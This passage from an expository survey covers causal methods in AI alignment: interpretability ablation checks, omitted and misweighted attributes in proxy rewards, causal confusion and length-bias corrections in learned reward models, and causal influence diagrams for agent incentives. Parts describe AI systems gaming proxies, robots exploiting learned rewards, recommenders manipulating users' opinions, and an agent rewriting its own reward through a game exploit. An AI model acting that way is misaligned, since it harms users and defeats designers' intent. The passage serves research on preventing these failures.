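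Researchers can also remove the subspace and see whether the model still does the task. Llama-3.1-8b got 99.1% of the two-digit sums right with the two coordinates intact and 98.8% without them. In ten trials that removed random two-dimensional subspaces instead, it got 99.12% ± 0.13% right. This comparison is necessary because removing any two dimensions from a large layer may do little.

The drop is slightly larger than for random subspaces, but far smaller than it would be if the tens digit depended on this variable. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 require a carry, so a model that never carried would get nearly half of such sums wrong.

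This check has a serious weakness, because when a component is ablated, others that are normally inactive can take over its work, as some attention heads in GPT-2 do on the names task. High accuracy after ablation is therefore strong evidence that the subspace is unused, but not proof. A large drop in accuracy can also mislead, since removing a subspace may put the network in a state it does not normally reach. The check cannot be used for the gender rule, because the model never followed that rule and so ablation cannot reduce its accuracy on it.

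Another safeguard is to train the same kind of map for a rule that nobody believes the model follows. Sutter and colleagues used the carry to add or subtract each number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, and every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. Success with 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses this coordinate to carry. But this control tests the class of maps, so it would probably give the same result in a network that has a linear carry variable somewhere else.

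Linear maps, like nonlinear ones, need testing on new inputs. Makelov and colleagues also trained directions on a single pair of facts to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may represent only "return the source's answer" and would probably fail on other facts.

Parasite features can pass this test. In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a sentence's topic (entertainment or food) to control whether Llama-3.1-8b judged its sentiment positive or negative. Copying the topic shifted the odds 37-fold on average on sentences made entirely from new nouns and adjectives. The two directions exist for new inputs as well as old ones.

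Measuring divergence can also miss a parasite feature. If an intervention on "the man" pushes the network toward a plural verb, the resulting state may be unusual for that sentence but resemble one that the network often reaches from plural subjects.

The score from any check needs a stated population and a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends specifying how the test draws its inputs and interventions, because changing either changes the claim. For example, a map that does nothing scores 50% if half of the test pairs require no change.

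When the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, Asiaee gives a simple 95% margin of √(ln 40/(2n)), which is about 17 percentage points for 64 pairs and 4 for 1,000. A researcher who keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin, which Asiaee also provides. Running more tests makes a feature's score more precise but doesn't show whether the feature is a parasite.

A failed check is evidence against a particular coordinate, but the model may still use the variable that coordinate was supposed to represent. Llama-3.1-8b gets nearly all its sums right, so it must account for carrying somehow. Sutter and colleagues note that it may represent carrying nonlinearly, in a form that neither a rotation nor their slightly more flexible map could isolate.

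## Choosing the variables a reward depends on

Interpretability researchers look for variables that a network already uses, whereas a reward designer chooses the variables that an AI system will try to increase. The system's score doesn't measure any variable the designer leaves out.

### Leaving out something that matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. The person's utility increases with every attribute. The robot maximizes a proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each one it includes. All the attributes draw on a shared resource, so beyond some point the robot can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

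If the robot's optimization settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

For example, let utility be √a + √b, where a and b share 10 units of the resource and neither can fall below 0. Utility is highest, at 4.47, when a and b are both 5. If the reward depends only on a, the robot moves all 10 units to a, leaving b at 0, and utility is 3.16.

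This loss occurs only if the two attributes compete, the reward for a never levels off, the robot optimizes fully, and b can fall far. If b could not go below 2, the robot would stop at a = 8 and b = 2, with a utility of 4.24. Whether the person loses overall also depends on the starting point. Suppose a and b both start at 2, leaving 6 units unused. If the robot adds these to a first, utility rises from 2.83 to 4.24, then drops to 3.16 as the robot takes from b. The person ends up better off than at the start, but worse off than if they had stopped the robot before it took from b.

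Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss has no limit. Their condition is that, for any level of utility, the states that reach this level with the available resources form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Roughly, going far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or drops utility below that level. This condition holds exactly when, for every proxy, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that utility ends up as low as one likes. The square-root example doesn't meet the condition because its utility is never negative, but a utility of −e^(−a) − e^(−b) does. With the same 10 units and a floor of −5 for b, a robot that maximizes a lowers utility from about −0.01 at (5, 5) to about −148.

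Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this theorem shows only that the outcome would be bad if the floors were low enough, and they may not be. The theorem also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth looks instead at the states where true utility is highest. If some omitted attribute is above its floor in all of those states, the robot can't end in any of them. The square-root example meets this simpler condition. Some omissions are harmless, however. If utility is a + 2b and a unit of either attribute takes the same amount of resources, rewarding only b gives the best result, because the person would also put everything into b.

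Including every attribute does not solve the problem if the reward weighs them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider proxies that increase with every attribute the person values but trade them off differently than the person would. They prove that such a proxy can lead to any state in which raising one attribute requires lowering another, including the worst of these states. In the square-root example, rewarding 2a + b, or even 1.01a + b, sends the robot to a = 10 and b = 0, as if the designer had left out b.

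The scale of each variable therefore matters more in choosing a reward than in most causal questions. Many theorems about latent variables leave scale undetermined, which doesn't affect whether one variable causes another. But if a learner recovers 2a and b from data and a designer rewards their sum, the robot will drive b to zero.

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If both attributes start at 2, the robot would raise the included one to 8 and leave the omitted one at 2. This works if the proxy gives the included attributes the same value the person would, but it requires knowing which attributes to protect, which is nearly as hard as listing everything in the reward. Measures of side effects are meant to avoid this difficulty.

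The other remedy is to update the reward regularly. At each step, the person rewards the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. At a = 2 and b = 8, an extra unit adds about 0.35 utility if it goes to a and 0.18 if it goes to b, so the person rewards a until the two gains are equal, at a = 5 and b = 5. Updating is guaranteed to help only if the robot moves slowly compared with the updates, doesn't waste resources and doesn't stop the person from changing the reward.

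### Rewards learned from preferences

Developers of language models often learn the reward from people's judgments instead of writing it by hand. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The reward model may come to depend on a feature that accompanies approval without causing it, which researchers call causal confusion.

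*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots. The researchers used a known true reward to generate 52,326 preferences, trained a reward model on them, and trained a robot on the reward model's scores. For comparison, they trained another robot on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
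|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave higher scores to the robots that failed more often, so the failures were not due to poor optimization. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. From there, moving closer to the mouth and moving toward the back of the head are the same movement, so the comparisons contained little evidence about which one people cared about. The reward model used the direction of movement, and the robot learned to push the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

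In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the distance to the target and on how hard the robot moved its joints. The reward model also received joint angles and speeds, and removing these greatly improved the robot's performance. A designer has to include every variable that matters, because of the omission problem, but also benefits from excluding the rest. Preference data alone often can't show which variables matter.

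Several recent methods try to build this distinction into reward models for language. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that an answer's quality depends only on causal attributes, such as factual accuracy, and not on spurious ones, such as length. They ask a language model to list the causal attributes and to rewrite answers so that they are better or worse on one of these attributes. Training on pairs of original and rewritten answers teaches the reward model to respond to the attribute that changed.

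A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also change its length. Srivastava and colleagues therefore attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Because neither answer helps with the new question, the reward model learns to give no credit for length alone. The designer doesn't need to name spurious attributes such as length. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, the method improved average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. The reward model also did better than others at picking the best answer from a large set, which is a mild form of optimization.

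Other methods do require the designer to name the features. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) trains reward models with an added term that discourages dependence on length, and reports better results than subtracting a simple length penalty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, and counts length as non-causal. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) intervenes while the reward model scores answers. It targets length along with the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the overlap in wording between question and answer.

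Woodward requires that the variables in a good set be able to vary independently, and these features can't all do so. For example, a three-character answer cannot contain ten exclamation marks. The bigger difficulty is deciding what it means to change only the length of an answer.

### The same answer, only longer

Suppose an answer consists of padding and facts that take 20 words each. A reward model gives 1 point per fact and subtracts 0.02 points per word of padding. An answer with 4 facts and 20 words of padding is 100 words long and scores 3.6. What happens to the score if the answer becomes 100 words longer?

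| What stays fixed | The extra 100 words | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The number of facts | 100 words of padding | −2 |
| The amount of padding | 5 facts | +5 |
| The ratio of facts to padding | 4 facts and 20 words of padding | +3.6 |

Length, like total cholesterol, is a merged variable, and setting it is an ambiguous intervention. The same reward model is biased against length in the first row and in favor of it in the others.

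Fitting an equation to the scores doesn't remove the ambiguity. With F for facts, P for words of padding and L for length, the score F − 0.02P can be written in two other ways:

- Score = 1.4F − 0.02L
- Score = 0.05L − 0.07P

A researcher who records each answer's facts and length will find that the reward includes a small penalty for length, while one who records padding and length will find a bonus for length. Both descriptions of the reward are exactly right for every answer.

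A common way to correct a reward model for length bias is to estimate the weight on length and subtract that term. In the first equation, this leaves 1.4F, which rewards facts. In the second, it removes all credit for facts, the most important attribute, and leaves −0.07P, which only penalizes padding, so an empty answer gets the highest possible score.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model's reliance on a feature as this kind of weight, and stresses that this reliance depends on the other features in the set and on the answers used to estimate it. The paper also notes that length can be more than a spurious feature. A longer answer may be more complete, and length is linked to other features such as hedging and flattery.

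Researchers can avoid the choice of equation by editing answers directly, but then the result depends on how they edit. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model to change one attribute of an answer and leave everything else alone. The model tends to fix typos too, which distorts a comparison with the original. *RATE* therefore has the answer rewritten a second time, to restore the original attribute, and compares the two rewrites.

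They tested this on film reviews, adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. In one case, the original scored −7.6, a rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, and a second rewrite that began with a vowel again also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct result, that starting with a vowel has no effect on the score. Comparing the original with the first rewrite wrongly suggests that it lowers the score by 2 points.

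For several leading reward models, this method found a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that what others had called length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The method cancels only changes that are equally likely in both directions, like fixing typos, and it assumes that these changes add to the score separately from the attribute of interest. Lengthening an answer tends to add detail and shortening it tends to remove detail, so these changes do not cancel. The result is therefore the effect of changing length in the way the rewriter did, which includes changing the detail. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, citing Hernán, who raised the same problem about obesity. They also point out that lengthening short answers can have a different effect from shortening long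 ones.

*CoLD* (2025) makes the choice of variables explicit for reward models that score steps in mathematical reasoning. It defines the effect of length as how much the reward changes with length when correctness stays fixed. That is reasonable for a proof step, which is either right or wrong. It is less clear what should stay fixed when someone asks for advice, because the extra words might be a useful warning.

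### Checks before training and failures under optimization

Before training anything on the reward, a designer can list the valued attributes that compete for the same resource and check whether the reward would still be high if an attribute it omits fell to its minimum. They can also estimate the effect of length with different sets of variables held fixed, and distrust a correction whose sign depends on which set they choose.

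They should also compare answers to the same question, since training favors some of these answers over others. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that subtracts the overall trend between length and reward. When they pooled all the answers from one set of questions, the method cut the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. The pooled figure was misleading, as with the kidney stones, because among answers to the same question, four of the five models were then biased against length, and in three of these the correlation was stronger than before the correction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that a different correction increased the correlation between length and reward from 0.37 to 0.44 in a model whose developers had already trained it to have no length bias.

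Even a careful check on ordinary answers can miss what optimization will find. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability are strongly correlated (about 0.88) over the model's ordinary answers. But always choosing the answer with the highest reward means always giving answer 3, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.4.

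Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. Developers usually train a language model to get high scores while penalizing it for moving away from its original behavior. Let β be the strength of that penalty. If the features of the original model's answers are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, then removing a weight of g on length changes the average of any other feature by

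−g × Cov(feature, length)/β,

compared with training on the uncorrected reward. The covariance is taken over the original model's answers. Suppose g and β are both 1. If longer answers from this model sound less confident (covariance −0.3) and are better (covariance 0.2), the correction raises confidence by 0.3 and lowers quality by 0.2. With another model, whose longer answers are worse and no less confident, the same correction would do only good.

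Reward models are usually tested on a fixed set of answers, so the results are the same whichever language model the developers later train. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no such test score can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. A designer can estimate the covariances by testing on the original model's own answers, but the formula is exact only under its simple assumptions.

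They also observed such a shift in practice when they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, repeating each run four times. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strong one, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test would have thought the penalty harmless. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

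Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a corrected reward on at least two different language models, either with a short training run or by generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. They recommend then measuring quality along with length, confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded.

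Sycophancy is on the list because it also varies with length. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had behaved badly in a personal conflict, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although it had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment. A shift toward an unmeasured feature would still go unnoticed. To detect a fall in quality, designers also need questions with checkable answers, like the trivia questions, and they don't have these when the reward concerns facts they can't observe.

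## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

A system that maximizes a reward may learn to change things that aren't part of the reward, if doing so increases the reward. For example, a recommender system that earns reward for clicks might do better by making its users' opinions more extreme and so more predictable. Designers would like to find such incentives before training. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, use causal models to look for them, which doesn't require a full understanding of how the agent works.

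### The graphical test

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, and the arrows into it come from whatever the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility node is a quantity the agent tries to maximize. Chance nodes are all the other variables. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into decisions, and an optimal policy maximizes expected total utility.

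*Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, the expected utility could change when X responds as if the agent had made a different decision while the actual decision stays the same.

We can test for such an incentive using only the graph. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility node. An older criterion asked only whether the agent would benefit from a change in X. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that, by that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

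The test is sound and complete relative to the diagram, which shows only which variables depend directly on which and so fits many different sets of equations. Soundness means that if the path is missing, no set of equations that fits the diagram produces the incentive, because either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect utility. Completeness means that if the path exists, at least one set of equations that fits the diagram produces the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by letting every variable on the path copy the one before it and setting all the others to zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1, and it would lose utility if X responded as if the decision were 0.

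A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, provided the diagram is correct, but an existing path shows only that the incentive is possible. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) discusses a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions. Because people read its answers, the system might learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, such as predicting a bankruptcy that the prediction itself causes. To prevent this, Armstrong proposes flipping a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the reward depends on whether it was correct.

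The system can't gain by influencing the world, whether the coin lands heads or tails. But a single diagram that covers both cases needs an arrow from the answer to the world (because of heads) and one from the world to the reward (because of tails), so it contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward. If each result of the coin flip has its own diagram, neither diagram contains that path.

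### Original and influenced opinions

*Agent Incentives* and Carey and colleagues both apply the test to a recommender system. If the reward is the number of clicks, there is a path from posts to the user's opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions. The proposed redesign rewards the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions. Its diagram has these arrows:

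- from original opinions to the model of the user, and from the model to predicted clicks, which are the reward
- from the model to the posts, because the recommender observes the model before it chooses
- from the posts to predicted clicks
- from original opinions and from the posts to influenced opinions

No arrow leads from influenced opinions to the reward. Posts still change opinions, but the diagram admits no incentive to change them.

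Suppose a modeler merges the two opinion nodes into one called "user preferences". The diagram now has a path from posts to preferences to the model to predicted clicks, so it admits an incentive to shift preferences.

The merged diagram also contains a loop, because the model affects the choice of posts. The test only applies to diagrams without loops, so the modeler has to drop the arrow from the model to the posts before using the test. The loop is a sign that one variable stands for two different times, as in the example of the careless camper and the "fire at some time".

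Which diagram is right depends on when the company fits its model of the user. If the company fits the model once, before it shows any posts, the posts can't affect the model. The diagram with separate nodes is then right, because the path in the merged diagram would have to run backwards in time. If the company refits the model every week, this week's posts affect next week's model. The diagram with separate nodes then lacks an arrow from influenced opinions to the updated model, and the merged diagram, though crude, leads to a better conclusion about the agent's incentives.

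Suppose a user clicks on 50% of balanced posts and 40% of angry ones, but a week of angry posts raises the rate for angry posts to 80%. With a fixed model, the best plan is to show balanced posts for both weeks, which earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. If the company refits the model after the first week, two weeks of angry posts earn 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, so a recommender that maximizes total reward over both weeks will shift the user's opinions.

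One response is to change what the recommender maximizes. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward and an approval score, ignoring later rewards. By the same graphical test, this agent has a control incentive on the current state and rewards but not on later states and rewards, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them. If each step lasts a week and approval is the same for all posts, the recommender would show balanced posts in the first week, because their immediate reward is higher (0.5 rather than 0.4). But this protection depends on where a step ends. If one step covers both weeks and the refitting between them, the shifted opinions are part of the current state, and the recommender again has a control incentive on them.

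### When the predictions contain the influence

Separating the opinion nodes and fixing the model may still not be enough. Suppose the company fits its click predictor once, using records of past users who each saw a long series of posts. Users who saw angry posts came to like them and clicked often, so the predictor gives a high score to any series of angry posts. The reward doesn't depend on whether the current user's opinions change, so the diagram has no path from those opinions to the reward, and the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over them. But it will still choose the posts that change opinions.

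*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this problem by giving each variable a second variable, its mechanism, which represents how the original variable depends on its causes. In the example, if opinions had responded differently to posts, the records, the predictor and the policy would all have been different. The mechanism for influenced opinions therefore affects the mechanism for the reward, which in turn affects the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user.

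The theorem about paths is still true, but it doesn't imply that the recommender won't systematically manipulate users. Kenton and colleagues say the example casts doubt on the reliability of graph-based incentive analysis, since two readings of one graph lead to opposite conclusions. They say such an analysis can be trusted provided that only the mechanisms of decisions respond to other mechanisms.

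Carey and colleagues had already noted that the predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions, and suggested fitting the predictor on users who each saw only one post. They also warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it.

| How the company makes its predictions | Path from posts through opinions to reward? | Would the recommender learn a different policy if posts stopped changing opinions? |
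|---|---|---|
| Fits them once, on users who each saw one post | No | No |
| Fits them once, on users who each saw a long series of posts | No | Yes |
| Refits them every week on current users | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows have the same diagram. To tell them apart, a designer has to know how the company gathered its data, or run an experiment, most likely in simulation. In the experiment, the designer would change how opinions respond to posts, rebuild the predictor, retrain the recommender and check whether the recommender's choices differ.

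### Removing an incentive along chosen paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea of the fixed user model. It calls a part of the world delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and it is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs deserve a reward.

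The designer first divides the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and an ordinary part, S. Each action then gets the score

expected utility if the agent takes action a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action.

This path-specific objective cuts every path from the action to Z, so an agent that maximizes it has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The designer can work out how Z would develop by simulating a trusted policy or by using a rule for how Z usually changes. More simply, the designer can keep Z at its present value, as the fixed user model does.

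In Farquhar and colleagues' smallest example, an agent fetches an ice cream. A long route gives a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. A short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. If the score is calculated as though the person stayed on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long route. However, if the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. It doesn't try to move the person to improve its score, but it makes no effort to protect them either.

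Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training in a simulated recommender system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty, which determines how often they return, as ordinary. The training slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy and left the change in loyalty about the same. But preferences drifted even when the system chose articles at random, because users in the simulation grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations made preferences drift faster because each user saw the same topics more often.

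The method also depends on being able to separate the delicate state from the ordinary state. Let L be a user's loyalty, Z be how far the user's opinions have moved, and the reward be L + Z. A helpful post raises L by 1, and an inflammatory post raises Z by 3. With Z held at its default of 0, the helpful post scores 1 and the inflammatory post scores 0, as intended.

The modeler could instead replace L with "engagement", E = L + Z, without losing any information. The reward is then E. If the modeler draws arrows from posts to E and to Z, holding Z at its default does not change E. The helpful post scores 1 and the inflammatory one scores 3, so the agent learns to inflame its users, even though the modeler has marked opinions as delicate.

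Both models correctly predict loyalty, opinions and reward for every post. But as in Hall's example, they differ in what stays fixed when Z changes, which is loyalty in the first model and engagement in the second. Merging variables causes similar problems. If the designer can measure only engagement, treating it as delicate removes the incentive to earn loyalty through good service, while treating it as ordinary leaves the incentive to shift opinions.

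Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality" into the nodes of a graph, and that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice. Beliefs are also hard to observe. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine the path-specific effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions. Stability is hard to prove, although one counterexample can disprove it.

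### What counts as an agent

So far, we have assumed that we know which system is the agent and what its objective is. Kenton and colleagues try to discover both by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

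The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left instead.

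Such experiments can also distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. The mouse would still respond to changes in the cheese's location even if getting the cheese had no further effects, so getting the cheese is a utility. The mouse's choice is a decision because the rule behind it adapts, and would stop adapting if the choice had no effects.

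Whether a system is an agent by this definition depends on what the system includes. If a heater starts cooling the room, an existing thermostat won't adapt, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a policy with frozen weights is usually not an agent, while the training process that produced it is.

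It also depends on which variables the modeler includes. Kenton and colleagues use a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

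If a model omits the real decision, the variables which that decision directly affects are treated as decisions instead, and if it omits the real utility, the variables that directly affect the utility are treated as utilities. These answers are consistent, since the designer chose a blueprint to get a certain thermometer and wanted that thermometer because it would give correct readings. But someone who reads the last row as a complete account would think the designer cared about the thermometer for its own sake.

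The actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, is a harder case. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's utility depends on how close its prediction is to that reward.

A modeler might treat only the critic in an actor-critic system as an agent. In one reasonable-looking diagram that does this, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's predictions to its utility. The graphical test then wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence either one, when in fact the system as a whole learns to influence the state to get reward. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with raising this problem.

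Their algorithm finds two agents. The critic adapts to changes in how actions affect the state. The actor doesn't, as long as the critic's rule stays the same, because the actor only follows the critic's predictions. This detailed diagram is correct, but the test for instrumental control incentives can't be applied to it because the test covers only a single agent. A coarser diagram that leaves out the critic has one agent, whose action affects the state and then the reward, and it gives the right answer on both. Leaving variables out works better here, whereas in the recommender example the modeler had to split a variable to get the right answer when the user model was fixed.

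Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and that experimenters can change every mechanism in ways the agents learn about. Another assumption rules out cases where a person and a robot share the same utility, in which the algorithm counts them as one agent. Someone must also choose the variables before the algorithm can run. Kenton and colleagues offer advice on that choice, much of it close to Halpern and Hitchcock's, and add that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithm finds an agent.

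### Where the diagram comes from

Everitt and colleagues list other limits of reading incentives from a graph. The analysis assumes a perfectly rational agent, and incentives often depend as much on what an agent believes as on what is true. The analyst also has to know the diagram, but an agent may find a causal path that its designers didn't include. In *Super Mario*, for example, a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward.

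Later work derives more of the diagram but still starts with a given set of variables. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) recovers the causal graph of an agent's environment from how the agent's policy adapts to changes. For example, a doctor's choice of treatments can reveal how two hidden conditions are related. In simulations with two such variables, the method found the correct structure about 90% of the time, even when the agent's choices could fall short of the best by up to 30% of the expected difference in utility. The method assumes the researcher knows the full set of variables and the agent's utility.

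*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a procedure for adding utility nodes to a causal graph. A variable gets a utility node if it contributes some value of its own, rather than mattering only as a means. Arrows run into that node from the variable and its direct effects. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses influence diagrams to model the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

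*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the whole approach descriptive, because it starts from a given causal graph and works out what the agent has an incentive to do. The paper instead proposes building a specified incentive into a running system and measuring whether the system's behavior changes. An incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem has no effect, however anyone describes it. This test could show that a diagram attributes an incentive to an agent that doesn't respond to it, but only for incentives someone thought to install.

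## Translating between an AI's variables and a person's

An analyst who draws an influence diagram chooses its variables, but the AI in the diagram may represent the world with different ones. This matters when people want an AI to protect or report on something they can't observe directly.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth observes that most of what people care about is inferred, not seen. Someone who wants a friend to be happy, not just to look happy, sees a smile and infers the happiness, which is a latent variable in the observer's model of the world. People also care about things they will never find out, such as what became of someone who went missing ten years ago.

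Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people object to mass graves only when the graves appear in the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee everything an action will do. Some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one.

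The AI should therefore aim at the variable rather than at people's estimate of it. But the variable is defined in their model. An AI that uses that model will predict no better than they do, and the variable may have no counterpart in a better model, as in Wentworth's extreme example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do.

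Translation is more likely to work for trees than for ghosts. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, so even an AI with a very different model has a reason to represent what trees have in common.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data, which they divide into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂. These could be measurements from two places. Their models make identical predictions about the data but may use different latent variables. A latent variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

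- Mediation: given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so it accounts for everything that one part reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring any region of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one region from the motion of the molecules in a distant one.

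Suppose Alice's latent and Bob's both satisfy mediation, and Alice knows nothing else about Bob's. By the theorem, she can be sure her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's latent is natural, redundancy gives two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal it. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they don't vary, so Alice's latent can't vary once Bob's is given. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's, which is why a natural latent is enough.

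The converse holds because Bob may use all of X₁ as his latent, or all of X₂. Either choice trivially satisfies mediation, since nothing in that part is left to vary. If Alice's latent must be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The conditions are the most general in the sense that a latent that fails redundancy may still be a function of the one Bob uses, but Alice can't know that without examining his model. The proof relies mainly on redundancy. But a constant also satisfies redundancy, so Alice's latent must satisfy mediation too, which ensures that it contains enough information to be worth translating. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

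Most identifiability theorems require several datasets that differ by interventions. This theorem requires only one distribution, but it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the data.

### Two batches of coin flips

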